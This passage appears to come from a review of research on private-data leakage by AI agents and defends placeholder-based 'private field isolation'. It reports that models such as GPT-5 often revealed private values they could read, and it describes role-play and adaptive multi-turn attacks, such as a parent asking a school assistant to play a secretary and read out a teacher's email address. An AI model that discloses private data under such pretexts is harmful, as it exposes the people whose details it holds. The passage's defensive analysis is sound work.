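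Many systems also don't sample from the full softmax distribution. Greedy decoding always outputs the most probable token, so an improbable one never appears. Moon and colleagues used greedy decoding wherever the model allowed it, and Das and colleagues used a setting that discards the least probable tokens. The results from Das and colleagues also fit the theorem badly. Their single-turn attacker had up to 2,000 attempts at extracting the confidential meetings and never succeeded, while attackers who adapted to the agent's replies often did.

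Read literally, the second assumption makes a trigger certain whenever the model can do the task, so the theorem assumes the leak it is meant to prove. The researchers probably mean only that a leak is then possible. In TRAP, models that completed most of their tasks still withheld the private value in some cases.

The softmax argument has a more basic problem. A model gives some probability to every string of digits, including the phone number of someone it has never read about. If any positive probability made a leak inevitable, the model would inevitably leak secrets it had never seen as well as those it had, and withholding the data would be no safer than instructing the model not to reveal it.

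Withholding private data from a model makes the model far less likely to reveal it. In TRAP, GPT-5 usually gave out a private value that it could read. A model that has never had access to a random ten-digit number has a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing it, or 1 in 10 million over 1,000 attempts. The person asking also can't tell the right guess from the wrong ones.

The benefit is smaller for secrets that are easy to guess. Someone with 1,000 independent tries would have about a 10% chance of guessing a random four-digit code. Hiding an email address that consists of its owner's name also offers little protection, since the user could guess it.

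### Replacing private values with placeholders

Moon and colleagues propose "private field isolation" for data in the prompt. Before the model reads a document, a program replaces each private value with a placeholder that describes it, such as a label for the buyer's tax number. The real values go into a separate table that the model can't read. To complete a task, the model puts the placeholder into a tool request, and the tool substitutes the real value after the model has finished writing.

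Suppose a parent wants to write to Calder. The school's assistant drafts the message and addresses it to the placeholder for her email address. The mail system then looks up the address and sends the message. If the parent asks the assistant to play a secretary and read out the address, it can't, because it has only the placeholder. The leakage rate should be close to zero with or without the persona, so there is hardly any persona effect to measure.

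The researchers tried three versions. In the first, they labelled the private fields correctly and used the original files to cover them precisely, even in images. In the second, they kept the correct labels but used text recognition to find the fields in the finished image. In the third, they used text recognition to read the image and a language model to label which parts were private.

With correct labels and precise masking, privacy scores reached 90% or more in every model tested, and task accuracy held up. Both scores were lower in the other two versions, which are closer to what a business could use. Text recognition sometimes left part of a value visible or covered something the model needed.

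Even the first version fell short of 100%. Some values extended beyond the area the researchers had covered, and some covered areas were too narrow for a readable placeholder. In other documents, a model could work out a date of birth from details that remained visible, such as an age and a birth month.

Moon and colleagues expect better text recognition and detection of personal data to close the gap between the versions. That seems right for finding a passport number in a scan, but less convincing for deciding what to hide, because a program that masks the document before anyone has asked a question has no information about who will receive the answer.

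The tools also need their own rules. If the school's mail system replaced placeholders anywhere in a message, a parent could get Calder's real address by asking the assistant to email them the placeholder. The mail system should fill in the address only in the recipient line. A tool can enforce this rule with ordinary code and check the user's login, so the protection no longer depends on how the model responds to a user's story.

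### Tasks that need the information itself

Field isolation suits tasks in which the model only has to pass a value along, as in TRAP. Each TRAP task named the operation and listed the details the tool required, so the model could succeed by putting the right placeholder in the right place.

Many useful tasks require the data itself. A model can't detect that two digits of an account number are swapped if it sees only a placeholder. Without the relevant details, it also can't explain a diagnosis to a patient, judge whether two medicines are safe together, or summarise a meeting. A separate tool could handle some tasks that need private data, for example by adding up salaries and returning only the total. But someone has to build that tool in advance, and a user who knows all but one of the salaries can work out the last one from the total.

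Free text is even harder to filter. It is easy to tell where a passport number starts and ends, but every sentence of a letter about a colleague's illness may be private, and replacing the whole letter would leave the assistant with nothing to work on.

Sometimes the user is also entitled to the value, such as the net pay on their own payslip. The application could display the figure without the model reading it, but it would then need its own way to decide which users may see which data.

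When a task allows it, keeping data out of the model's context seems to be the most reliable protection. In Zhang's role-play experiment, the models' use of hidden facts also fell to zero once each character's input contained only what that character could have noticed.

None of this helps with memorised data. Replacing Calder's address in a document leaves any copy in the model's weights intact, and a user could ask for the address without supplying a document. To withhold it, the developer would have had to remove it from the training data before anyone knew that a parent would ask a model playing a secretary for it.
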